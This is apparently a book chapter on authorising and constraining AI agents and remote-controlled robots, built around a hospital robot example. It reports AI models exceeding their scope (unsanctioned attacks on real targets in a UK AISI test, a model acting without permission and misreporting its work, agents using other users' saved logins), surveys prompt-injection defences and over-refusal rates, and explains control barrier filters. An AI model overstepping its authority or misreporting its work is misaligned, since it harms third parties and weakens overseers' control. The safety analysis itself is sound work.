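*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules and denies any call that no rule allows. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The to-do list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules for those tools. A separate program compares the old rules with the new ones. Somebody has to approve the new rules if they allow more, but if they allow less, for instance by limiting posts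 to one recipient, they take effect at once. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with hidden attacks, the system cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the failures on ASB involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

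These results are weaker evidence for the approval step than they seem, because in the main tests Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval did nothing, and the low figures depended on a language model (GPT-4o) writing sensible rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which a nurse might tolerate. The paper's overview divides updates into those that add permissions and those that only remove them, but an update can also swap one permission for another. A designer should require approval for any update that adds a permission, even if it also removes others.

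Other systems put the check at a similar point, with different effects on usefulness. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) check each tool call immediately before it runs, and report that agents' usefulness fell by at most three percentage points. A search for attacks adapted to the defence failed against all 30 targets, but a true success rate of nearly 10% could still produce that result. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that issues a one-time approval for the exact bytes that will run, so nothing can change between approval and execution. The attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. If such refusals were independent, a ten-step errand would have only a 31% chance of avoiding them all. The three systems were tested against different attacks, so their results can't be used to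 rank them.

### What trained obedience adds

AI companies also train their models to rank instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's rules first, then the instructions of the business deploying the model, then those of the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also gives businesses more trust than users by default, but a business may not direct Claude to work against users.

In this ranking, the hospital is the deploying business, and the nurse and the volunteer are both users. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different end users, so they had to put everyone's words into one user role and attach a name to each request. A model handling the volunteer's request may therefore have only a label in the text indicating that she isn't a nurse.

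One study tested 26 models with simulated colleagues. In one test, the model guarded confidential information, such as a salary database, and had to answer authorised people while refusing others, some of whom falsely claimed authority. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to answers. Similarly, a hospital robot could keep drugs secure but refuse many of the nurses who are entitled to them.

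Models do worse against attacks designed to misuse their permissions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of four models in two agent designs, with 500 attacks on each combination. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded in one design and 79.05% in the other, where writing a plan first generally helped the agent resist. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they were better at following complicated instructions. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these figures don't show how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use.

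Training can still help a lot. On AgentDojo, with no other defence, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o. Adding Progent's checks reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate to 0.5%. The hospital would want a well-trained model as well as a program that checks it, since the program has fewer steps to refuse if the model rarely proposes forbidden ones.

### Models that went beyond their task

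An AI may also exceed its scope without being attacked. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the most serious attempts failed.

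The agents' task was to attack computer systems. They had live internet access, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block misuse for cyberattacks. Because these conditions were unusual, the 8% of runs in which something went wrong is a poor estimate of how often something would go wrong with an AI that delivers linen.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of the test to examine, for the institute, whether the model had simply misunderstood where the test ended. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. Asking an AI about its limits therefore gives a designer only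 weak evidence that it will keep to them.

OpenAI has reported a milder form of the problem in a model meant for everyday work. In September 2026 it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

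The evidence comes from OpenAI's internal tests, and neither article gives a rate. The trade-off is still plausible, because a door that won't open blocks the task whether it is stuck or locked for a reason. If the robot finds the pharmacy closed, a persistent AI will look for another way to get the codeine. Khan's token allows no other stops, so a program can block a detour to ward 8's medicine cupboard even if the AI rates it as helpful.

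### Requests that conflict

The overlap rule doesn't help when two people make conflicting requests and both are entitled to what they ask for. For example, one nurse might want the robot to wait beside bed 14 while another wants it to take blood to the lab at once.

Yang and colleagues tested conflicts of this kind in an office setting. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, and an engineer asks the AI to help continue it. The AI has to select the valid requests and then carry them out. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at selecting them, scoring 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. Conflict made models worse at carrying out the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%.

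The test gave each person an authority level from 1 to 10, and the higher level took priority. Yang and colleagues warn against copying this in practice, and argue that authority should come from ownership, delegation and consent. For example, outranking a volunteer doesn't give a consultant authority over what is in a patient's locker, since neither of them owns it.

The hospital can settle most conflicts in advance by ranking urgent samples above medicines and medicines above linen, and by serving equal requests in order of arrival. An ordinary program keeps the queue, so a nurse can't get served sooner by sounding more desperate. If one request would undo another, as when a second nurse tells the robot to return Khan's codeine, the robot keeps its drawer locked and contacts both nurses.

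### Memory carried from one person to the next

An AI that remembers earlier work can save people from repeating themselves, but it may also use one person's information or authority when working for someone else. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. It learns one scientist's preferred methods for growing crystals and saves them in shared notes. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the notes and reveals work that the first scientist hasn't published.

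In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a simulated world of apps with 99 users, whose 763 past logins were stored in one shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the memory search returned another user's login. The agents rarely used it, and did so mainly when the memory lacked the current user's own login and the search returned a single wrong one, worded as if it belonged to the current user.

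So and colleagues then created that situation deliberately. All seven models used the other person's login in 80–94% of runs and changed that person's account in up to 43%. In one run, an agent used somebody else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and passed every test the benchmark set for the task. The runs were set up to provoke this mistake, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens in normal use.

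Naming the owner in each memory entry reduced misuse from 92 runs to one across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect. The names slightly reduced performance when memory contained no wrong logins, with each model completing three to five fewer tasks. Entries with the wrong owner's name brought back much of the misuse, so the name has to come from the login system, not the AI's guess about who was speaking.

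So and colleagues treat the names as a second layer behind access control. In their tests, only a separate memory for each user kept other people's logins out of the search results altogether. The hospital gives each requester a separate memory, so if a volunteer asks for "the same as last time", the robot looks up her last request and not the nurse's. The robots share only the map and the door timings. The hospital keeps credentials out of memory because the server can issue a new token for every errand.

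### Robots that take instructions in words

Progent's rules cover only text, so they can't be used to assess a camera image. For a robot, the same instruction can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is in the room. For example, "Leave the box by the door" is fine if the door leads to the linen store, but dangerous if it is a fire exit.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks whether a robot's plans are safe in its surroundings. Its designers write general rules, such as a ban on blocking emergency exits. A language model separate from the robot's planner uses these rules and a description of the scene to produce constraints on particular places and objects. A conventional program then changes any part of the plan that conflicts with the constraints, while keeping as much of the user's request as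 it can. In tests in simulation and on a real robot, attackers used prompts to try to make the planner behave harmfully. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

The conventional program can enforce only the constraints it receives, so if the scene description leaves out an exit, no constraint will protect that exit. RoboGuard checks only the plan, so a robot still needs filters on its physical motion in case someone steps in front of it while it carries out the plan.

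A check for dangerous plans doesn't replace the check on authority, either. The robot moved safely when it brought the volunteer her painkiller, driving slowly, keeping the fire doors clear and stopping beside the bed.

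## Enforcing the limits inside the machine

The pharmacy's dispensing machine checks Khan's token with an ordinary program, and the language model can't skip that check. Every other limit also needs a program or a switch to stop commands that violate it, because a table of permissions can't block commands by itself.

### Why a limit on the screen doesn't bind

A limit is easiest to show on the operator's screen, but the screen can't block commands sent from elsewhere. When a trainee logs in, the hospital's software greys out the Drive button, which keeps him from pressing it by mistake. The robot only receives a message over the network, which looks the same whether or not the button was grey. An outdated copy of the station software could send that message, and so could an engineer's test program or an intruder. An AI on the robot gives its commands without using the screen.

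Warnings are weaker still, because someone has to notice them. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people operate a pair of robot arms while watching a camera image. For 20 of them, the software sometimes took over an arm to help, and a pop-up message announced it. People concentrating on the image overlooked the messages, which led to minor conflicts over control of the arm. A red warning might have caught more attention, but the operator would still have had to act on it. Germany's speed rule for slow connections relies on the operator in the same way.

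### Four places to enforce a limit

A designer can enforce a limit at the operator's station, on the server that handles logins and assignments, in software on the machine, or in hardware that works without any of that software.

| Place | What it is good for | If the network fails | If the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator station | Explaining limits and catching slips | Its checks no longer reach the machine, which may still be moving | It can't block commands that the AI issues on board |
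| Server | Certificates, cancelled delegations and limits shared by several machines | The machine must refuse new commands or rely on an earlier pass until it expires | It can refuse the AI a new pass but may be too slow to stop a movement in progress |
| Onboard software | Speed, distance, position and preconditions | It keeps working | It keeps working if it runs separately from the AI and doesn't depend on the AI's description of the scene |
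| Hardware interlock | A few absolute limits, such as an emergency stop | It keeps working | It keeps working, but it blocks good commands along with bad ones |

The machine should enforce limits on motion because it has the latest measurements. For example, Tesla allows direct control only from a standstill, and the car itself has to check that it is stopped because the speed on the operator's screen is already out of date. The server is better placed to check facts that change elsewhere, such as whether a certificate is still valid.

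A hardware interlock should be simple enough for an engineer to test completely. On the hospital robot, the stop button and the bumper each cut power to the wheels through a relay. The same design would be a mistake in a robot arm without brakes, because the arm would sag and might drop what it was holding.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, show how several layers can work together. Their two-armed robot drills holes and fits brackets to a mock façade in a laboratory, while an operator in a virtual reality (VR) headset guides it. The software normally blends the operator's commands with its own, and the operator can take over by squeezing a grip button. The command that reaches the motors is

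- zero, if the emergency stop or another interlock is active
- the operator's command after filtering, if the operator has taken over
- the blended command after filtering, in all other cases.

The filter enforces limits on workspace, speed, force and contact. The operator can overrule the AI, but neither can press harder than the force limit allows. The emergency stop doesn't depend on the filter, because it is a separate interlock in hardware and software.

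### Virtual fixtures

A safety filter needs a description of what the machine must avoid. The older way to provide one is a virtual fixture, a guide or boundary that exists only in the control software. The operator supplies the motion and the fixture constrains it, as a ruler guides a pencil. In surgery, a guiding fixture might keep a tool on a planned cut, and a forbidden-region fixture might keep it away from an artery.

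The designer of a forbidden region has to decide how the tool should move as it approaches. If the software removes only the motion that would enter the region, the tool can reach the boundary at full speed, and an arm can't stop instantly. At 0.30 m/s, an arm that responds a tenth of a second late travels 3 cm past the boundary.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids this by slowing the approach. Let *h* be the safety margin, the distance that remains before the tool reaches the edge of the forbidden region. It is positive outside the region, zero at the edge and negative inside. The filter limits how fast *h* may shrink:

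dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the constant α. As the margin gets smaller, so does the permitted speed of approach. Many commands may satisfy this rule, so the filter picks the one closest to what the operator asked for. If *u* is the command that the filter sends and *u₀* is the operator's, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

A command that already satisfies the rule is its own closest match, so it passes unchanged.

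Suppose a robot's hand is 0.10 m from a switch it must not touch, and the designer wants a stand-off of 0.05 m. The margin is then

h = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 m

If the hand moves straight at the switch at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at speed *v*. With α set to 2 per second, the rule becomes v ≤ 2h, which allows 0.10 m/s. An operator who asks for 0.30 m/s gets 0.10 m/s. If she also asks for 0.20 m/s parallel to the panel, she gets all of it, because that motion doesn't bring the hand closer.

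If she keeps pushing towards the switch, the margin falls as

h(t) = 0.05 e^(−2t)

After one second the hand is 5.7 cm from the switch and moving at just over 1 cm/s. In this idealised case it never quite reaches the stand-off.

If the robot's estimate of the distance could be off by 0.02 m, the hand might be only 0.08 m from the switch, with a margin of 0.03 m and a safe speed of 0.06 m/s. Because the true distance is unknown, the filter has to subtract the possible error from *h* before applying the rule. Better sensors would let the operator work faster near the switch without changing the stand-off.

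### Filtering the blended command

When an AI shares control, the designer must also decide whether to filter the operator's and the AI's commands before or after combining them. Suppose the operator steers the hand to the left of a lamp and the AI steers it to the right. Both paths are safe, but their average goes into the lamp. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the filter after the blend, as Chen and colleagues do.

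Guler and colleagues compared the barrier filter in simulation with an older method that penalizes closeness to an obstacle but allows it if the task outweighs the penalty. They ran each method 40 times on each of two tasks. In the first, the arm had to follow a path through a shelf, and the path was deliberately set to clip the frame. The average number of collisions was 16.8 with the barrier filter and 19.3 with the older method. In the second, which had moving obstacles, the average was 2.05 with the barrier filter and 1.55 with the older method. They report that contacts were markedly shorter and shallower with the barrier filter in both tasks.

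The software allowed contact even though the barrier is a hard limit in the mathematics. The program works in steps and approximates the geometry at each one, so the arm can briefly cross the boundary between steps. The stand-off distance has to be large enough to cover this error as well as sensor error.

The filter also treats moving obstacles as if they were standing still. If a nurse reaches towards the robot's hand at speed *w*, the rule in the worked case becomes

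v ≤ 2h − w

With *h* at 0.05 m and *w* at 0.5 m/s, the hand would have to back away at 0.40 m/s. A filter that ignores her movement would let the hand keep approaching at 0.10 m/s.

### A humanoid at electrical switches

Electricians often have to operate one switch in a row of similar ones. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, November 2026) reported tests of a barrier filter for this job. The tests used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, whose arms followed the movements of an operator in a VR headset. The robot stood in front of two wall-mounted switches, neither of them live, with a rigid tool on its right wrist.

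While the robot stands still, its head camera measures the scene, and the software uses selected regions of the image to build a model made of boxes. The operator chooses the target switch, and the software removes it from the forbidden objects, leaving the other switch and two areas of wall. About 50 times a second, the filter applies the closest-command rule to keep the tool at least 5 cm from each remaining object.

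The margin may shrink by at most 35% per step, which corresponds to an α of about 17.5 per second. This is much more permissive than the 2 per second in the worked case. An operator approaching the wrong switch at 0.30 m/s would notice nothing until the tool was about 6.7 cm from its box. If the tool reaches the boundary and the operator keeps pushing, the arm returns to its starting pose and stays there until the operator recalibrates the system and explicitly commands it to resume.

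The operator made 12 attempts, six at each of two standing positions. In each attempt, they operated the target switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other switch.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Target switch operated | 10 of 12 attempts |
| Automatic return when the tool approached the wrong switch | 11 of 12 attempts |
| Wrong switch operated, by the operator's report | None |
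| Smallest measured gap at an automatic return | 49.04 mm, against a limit of 50 mm |

Both failures to operate the target happened after the operator had changed the target to the other switch, which the operator said the single tool could not reach. The gap fell slightly below the limit because the arm lagged behind its commands.

In the attempt without an automatic return, the tool moved past the edge of the wrong switch's box. The geometry program could no longer calculate the limits there, so the arm froze. The software had no timeout, and the arm stayed frozen for 61 seconds, until the operator requested a manual return.

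Twelve attempts are too few to estimate how often the filter would fail. The researchers also didn't repeat them without the filter, so they can't show how often this operator would have hit the wrong switch. They did make that comparison in simulation, where the robot pressed a button with one finger. Five of nine runs were safe without a filter, and all nine were safe with the most detailed filter.

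An intermediate version allowed the whole hand to touch the target, and in three of nine runs another part of the hand touched something it shouldn't have, such as the guard around the button. Permission is equally coarse in the real robot's filter, but this matters less with a rigid tool than it would with fingers. A command list for a robot with hands should specify which part of the hand may touch the target.

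The real robot's scene model also can't change once a session has started, so it would not include an electrician who stepped up to the panel. The filter doesn't check the automatic return either, which could move the arm into her. The system needs live sensing that also covers the return before anyone uses it near people.

### What geometry can't express

Liu and colleagues leave the choice of target to the operator and the utility's procedure, which may require reading the nameplate and confirming the order of steps. If the operator selects the wrong switch, the filter lets the tool reach that switch and keeps the tool 5 cm away from the correct one.

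Similarly, suppose the patients in beds 14 and 15 have swapped places, and the hospital robot arrives at bed 14 with codeine for the woman who used to be there. It has kept its distance from everybody and stopped where it should, but it is in front of the wrong patient. Distance and speed measurements can't be used to determine who a person is or whether she has consented.

Designers can turn some rules about handling an object into geometric limits. *Sampling-Based Grasp and Collision Prediction for Assisted Teleoperation* (Manschitz, Gueler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of limiting a cup's angle so that a robot can carry water without spilling it. The paper's own system uses neural networks to predict whether an arm position would break a collision or grasping constraint, and the predictions were 93.6% to 99.0% accurate on test data. Collisions with movable objects were the hardest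 to predict. That accuracy may be good enough for helping an operator, but a limit that protects people needs another check.

The hospital can let another system determine the patient's identity and have the robot enforce the result. At the bedside, the robot scans the patient's wristband and compares it with the delegation token. The drawer unlocks only if they match and a nurse has shown her badge. The operator cannot skip the scan, because a wrong guess about the patient would then open the drawer. The scan can't detect that a patient was given the wrong wristband, but neither could a distance sensor.

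### When stopping is dangerous

When a filter can't find a safe command, it usually stops the machine. Liu and colleagues' robot arm holds its position. The robot that Manschitz and colleagues tested checks 1,024 possible positions at each step and stays where it is if none satisfies the constraints. Stopping does little harm when the machine is next to a switch that isn't live or above a table.

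Freezing the arm could do more harm with the construction robot, which presses its drill into the wall with a force of 30 N. If the arm froze halfway through a hole, the drill might stay jammed against the concrete. Depending on the violation, Chen and colleagues' filter can reduce or reject a command, stop the robot, or start a planned retraction. For a car, the equivalent is the minimal risk manoeuvre.

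A timeout would have helped the humanoid. Of its arm's 158 freezes, 148 lasted no more than two control steps, or about 0.04 seconds. In ten of the 12 attempts, the longest freeze was half a second or less. In the other two, the longest freezes were 8.7 and 61 seconds. Starting a retreat after one second would have shortened those two freezes without affecting the other ten attempts. But the arm couldn't have planned a new route during the 61-second freeze, because the geometry program had failed. It would have needed to retrace its path, with a separate sensor to check that nobody had stepped into the way.

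Limits can also conflict. Suppose the hospital robot is leaving a lift when a visitor stops in front of it. The filter prevents it from moving closer to her, but the rule for lifts requires it to get clear before stopping. The hospital has ranked the limit that protects people above the rule for lifts, so the robot stays where it is, keeps the lift doors open by radio and asks her to step aside. If nobody had ranked the two limits, the robot might edge back and forth between the closing doors.

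### What filters cost the operator

A filter that protects the machine's surroundings can still make the operator's work slower and more irritating. The best evidence suggests that the size of each correction bothers operators more than how often the filter intervenes.

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested 83 people in a racing simulator. One group drove with a filter that replaced their steering and braking only at the last possible moment. Another drove with a barrier filter that changed their commands as little as possible. A third group had no filter.

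The barrier filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Drivers with the barrier filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter. Compared with drivers without a filter, they had significantly fewer failures, such as leaving the track, and showed no significant difference in how much control they felt, although this doesn't prove that they felt equally in control. The two filters didn't differ significantly in safety. The participants sat at a steering wheel with no added network delay, so remote operators might react differently.

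People switch off safety functions that annoy them. Oh and colleagues mention lane-keeping systems that can make a car bounce from one lane marking to the other. Some drivers disable these systems even though they reduce lane departures.

Pauses have a similar effect. Manschitz and colleagues asked six people to clear objects from a table with a pair of robot arms. With assistance, they succeeded in all 12 trials and took 90.5 seconds on average. Without it, they succeeded in 10 of 12 and took 87.6 seconds. The assisted robot sometimes waited in front of an object until it found a workable grasp, which especially bothered the more experienced operators. Manschitz and colleagues conclude that operators should be able to switch easily between assistance and plain remote control.

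This is reasonable for help with grasping, but not for a limit that protects other people. One of the two failed trials without assistance ended in a collision and an emergency stop. The designer should therefore separate the help from the limits, so that operators can turn off only the help. Chen and colleagues' grip button, for example, turns off the AI's contribution but leaves the filter on.

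Guler and colleagues' experiment with people gives this some support. Ten participants tried six combinations of AI help and collision avoidance in VR. Most favoured either no assistance or AI help with the barrier filter. The paper's abstract reports that AI help with the barrier filter increased perceived safety and trust, but no two combinations differed significantly in their overall ratings. Without the barrier filter, AI help tended to increase collisions. Collisions were fewest with the barrier filter and no AI help, although the sample was too small for firm conclusions. An operator who dislikes the AI's help may therefore lose little safety by declining it, as long as the filter stays on.

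First impressions of an assisted machine can be misleading, because people need time to learn how it behaves. On the first task in Liang and colleagues' study, participants without assistance rated their mental workload at 4.3 out of 10 on average, while the two assisted groups averaged 5.9 and 6.2. Each group had only ten people, so some of the difference may be chance. Even so, it would be better for the hospital to ask its operators about a new filter after several weeks than on the first afternoon.

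None of these experiments followed operators through months of paid work, which would give workarounds time to develop. In the electrical system, an operator who can't get close enough to a switch could select its neighbour as the target, which would remove the neighbour's box. The filter would then run normally while protecting the wrong object. The software could prevent this by requiring a scan of the nameplate whenever the target changes.

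The filter sometimes blocks a movement that the operator correctly judges to be safe. Feng and colleagues note that operators may override a robot's warnings because of their own experience. At the hospital, the robot's sensors might register a thin curtain across a corridor as a wall. After ten blocked nudges in a week, a certified operator may start asking the incident responder to drive through it, which takes the responder away from real emergencies. The hospital therefore gives operators a key to report a mistaken block. A technician reviews the most frequent reports every week and would fix this one by tying back the curtain.

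## Deciding who can refuse or overrule a command

Reporting that a command was blocked by mistake does not unblock it. Who may overrule a refusal depends on who refused and why. A technician can correct a robot that mistakes a curtain for a wall, but cannot decide that a patient was wrong about wanting her door shut.

In the hospital's formula, P contains the commands that the people on site allow. P is hard to write down in advance because these people come and go, change their minds, and may not know that someone is operating the machine remotely.

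### What 1X promises the people at home

NEO is a $20,000 humanoid robot for housework, made by the Californian company 1X. It comes with only basic skills. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced that owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it can't do on its own. The expert wears a virtual reality headset, sees the home through the robot's cameras and controls its movements.

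According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, the experts are 1X employees in the United States, and they can connect to the robot only after the owner schedules a session and lets them in by voice or phone. While an expert is connected, the rings of light in place of the robot's ears change colour. The owner can also mark places that the robot may not enter. Ynetnews' *NEO* adds that an app lets owners set the hours when operators may take control.

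1X has also promised to blur people, but reports describe the promise differently. SMARTmania writes that 1X will blur the people in view, whereas Ynetnews limits the promise to the faces of those who don't wish to appear. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says only that the robot can "potentially" blur people. Unlike software that blurs everyone, software that blurs on request has to recognise the person who asked, and it leaves a guest who has never heard of the setting visible.

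There is little evidence of how these controls work in practice. In a demonstration for *The Wall Street Journal*, a person controlled everything the robot did. According to SMARTmania, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. This shows how much help it needed, but not how well the controls protect people. In late September 2026, 1X was still taking pre-orders. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* described the company's delivery schedule as a plan, not as evidence of widespread use in homes.

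Some weaknesses are clear without testing. If NEO is barred from the bedroom, it can still see in from the hall, because it has two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height. The software would also have to black out that part of the picture. The ban also applies when the robot works alone, so it won't clean an off-limits room. An owner might prefer to let the AI clean the bathroom and keep only the experts out, which requires a separate limit for each form of control.

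The coloured rings help only people who know what the colours mean. 1X's product page for *NEO* describes the rings as showing "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)" and doesn't mention remote control. A plumber who sees the colour change might reasonably conclude that the robot needs charging. A spoken announcement at the start of each session would be clearer. The designer should also wire the light to the video connection, so that no software fault can send pictures while the light is off.

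Remote experts may be a permanent arrangement. In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, 1X chief executive Bernt Børnich says remote operation will never disappear. When he travels, he uses a NEO robot to attend meetings at his company.

### Who consents for guests and children

Suppose the son of the woman in her eighties buys a NEO for her. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) defines "you" as the individual who places the order, and that person declares that they have read and consent to the privacy policy. The son would therefore make this declaration, although his mother will live with the robot.

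1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) doesn't help her much. The 27 October 2025 version covers contact details, payments, website visits and job applications, but not the video from a robot's cameras. Its clause on children says only that the website isn't directed at them, so it doesn't cover a grandchild playing in front of the robot. 1X may write separate terms for the robots it delivers, and it should, because neither document mentions the other people in the house.

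If a son owns the robot in his mother's flat, requiring the owner's approval for remote sessions doesn't protect her from him. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset, so he could look round her flat from his office without involving an expert. She needs to be able to admit or refuse each session herself, on the robot, without his app.

The household also has to decide separately whether a remote expert may see inside the home and whether 1X may keep and use what the robot records. Børnich told *The Wall Street Journal* that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 accepts a "social contract" under which 1X gets data to improve it. However, TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company's assurance that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. An owner who opts out of training still has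 to let the expert see inside, because the expert can't load the dishwasher without seeing the dishes. A guest might accept being seen for ten minutes but object to 1X keeping the recording.

A workable rule is that people decide about commands that affect them directly. These include commands that film them, touch them or their belongings, or send the robot into a room where they expect privacy. Let *Pᵢ* contain every command that person *i* allows, along with all those that don't affect person *i*. For *n* people on site,

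P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

The plumber can refuse to appear on video, but he can't forbid the robot to fold towels in another room. If nobody has asked him, *P* excludes the commands that affect him, because commands are denied by default. His arrival can therefore shrink *P* during a session, and the robot has to notice him, pause the video and ask him.

A parent can decide for a small child, but the robot should still stop when the child tells it to. If an adult can no longer decide for herself, whoever has legal authority to make such decisions should decide for her, and paying for the robot doesn't give someone that authority.

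People also need to be able to withdraw consent during a session. The video can end at once. If the robot is holding a wine glass, it might use its own software to lower the glass to the nearest clear surface, or hold still if it can't find one.

An opinion piece in The Robot Report argues that 1X would need to be upfront about when people control its robots remotely, and should protect the operators' anonymity. 1X could do both by numbering each session, so that someone could complain about an operator without learning the operator's name.

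### Viewing as a permission

On many remote systems the picture appears as soon as the operator connects. A designer who follows default denial would instead put each view on the command list, with an entry naming the camera or microphone, the area it may cover, the level of detail and when access ends. "Show the floor within two metres, with people blurred" and "show the bedroom" are then separate commands, and an operator can have the right to only one of them.

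The robotaxi companies differ in what they let remote operators see. Motional's operators have only the outside cameras and sensors. Zoox told the senator in a letter that its operators have no access to riders' personal information, and that sensitive information may not leave the operations centre or be put on personal devices. But the letter also says that the operators' tool shows them the sights and sounds that the car's software detects. A ban on access to personal information doesn't settle whether an operator may see, for example, a passenger asleep on the back seat.

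Operators need to see inside the car for some tasks. Waymo's operators check whether anyone is in the car and whether it is clean, which Motional's operators probably couldn't do with their cameras. The narrowest permission for a cleanliness check would allow access to the cabin camera only after the passenger has left, and only until the operator has reported whether the car is clean. To check for a passenger who won't get out, the operator has to look while the person is still there, but a blurred outline would be enough.

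The permission should also cover copies of the streamed data. May Mobility says in its letter that it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to an operator once the session ends, but that it records its operators' screens for training. If those recordings include the camera picture, the company still keeps a copy of it.

Blurring the people in a home robot's video leaves everything else visible. SMARTmania points out that an expert could still see the dirty dishes and the letters on the table. An operator loading the dishwasher needs to see the rack, the plates and the robot's hands, so the software could black out the rest until the operator asks to see more.

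Taking away a camera view can make other commands unsafe. If a hospital robot's camera is off in a patient's room because she doesn't want it on, the operator can't see well enough to drive there. Each entry on the command list should therefore name the view it requires, and the robot should refuse the command when that view isn't available.

### A patient who can't change her mind

In telesurgery, a surgeon at a console operates through a robot on a patient somewhere else. On 7 September 2001, Jacques Marescaux, in New York, removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, where a surgical team stood by. The connection held, so the operation didn't test how well the team could take over.

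A patient can refuse an operation, or refuse to have it done remotely, but only before she is under anaesthetic. After that, the team beside her has to be able to stop it for her, so the surgeon at the bedside needs the right to take control without asking permission.

The bedside surgeon should be able to take control without the remote surgeon's agreement. The remote surgeon may reasonably object, since they may have done the operation hundreds of times and know that an alarming moment will pass, and a needless interruption can harm the patient too. But the bedside team can see bleeding outside the camera's view, they can reach the patient, and they are the only people who can act when the connection fails. A rule that required the remote surgeon's agreement would stop them from acting in that case. For the same reason, the remote surgeon should get control back only when the bedside surgeon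 returns it.

If the link fails, stopping the instruments is only the first step. One instrument may be holding an artery closed, and another may be resting against tissue that moves as the patient breathes. Before the operation, the team should agree which instruments hold still, which ones withdraw, and how long to wait for the link to return. They might wait 30 seconds while the surgeon is working through fat, but not if a blood vessel is open.

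A nurse can press a stop button, but somebody in the room must also be able to treat the patient afterwards. A strict rule would require the bedside surgeon to be able to finish the operation without the robot. This is the safest arrangement, but it defeats much of the purpose of telesurgery for a small hospital that wants a distant specialist because nobody there can do the operation. A looser rule would require the local team only to stop the bleeding, close the wound and transfer the patient. This could be acceptable for an operation that can wait a day, but not for one where half-finished surgery is more dangerous than none. The patient should know which rule applies before she agrees to the operation.

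### A wrong answer in Austin

In the cases so far, people on site overrule somebody far away. A machine may also have to refuse what a remote human tells it. All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their machines would do this. The conditions in Tesla's letter don't quite provide for such a refusal, because they restrict what an operator can do but don't include a check on whether the operator's advice is right.

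The Austin school bus case mentioned earlier shows where this assurance can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating it, so the facts in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) are preliminary.

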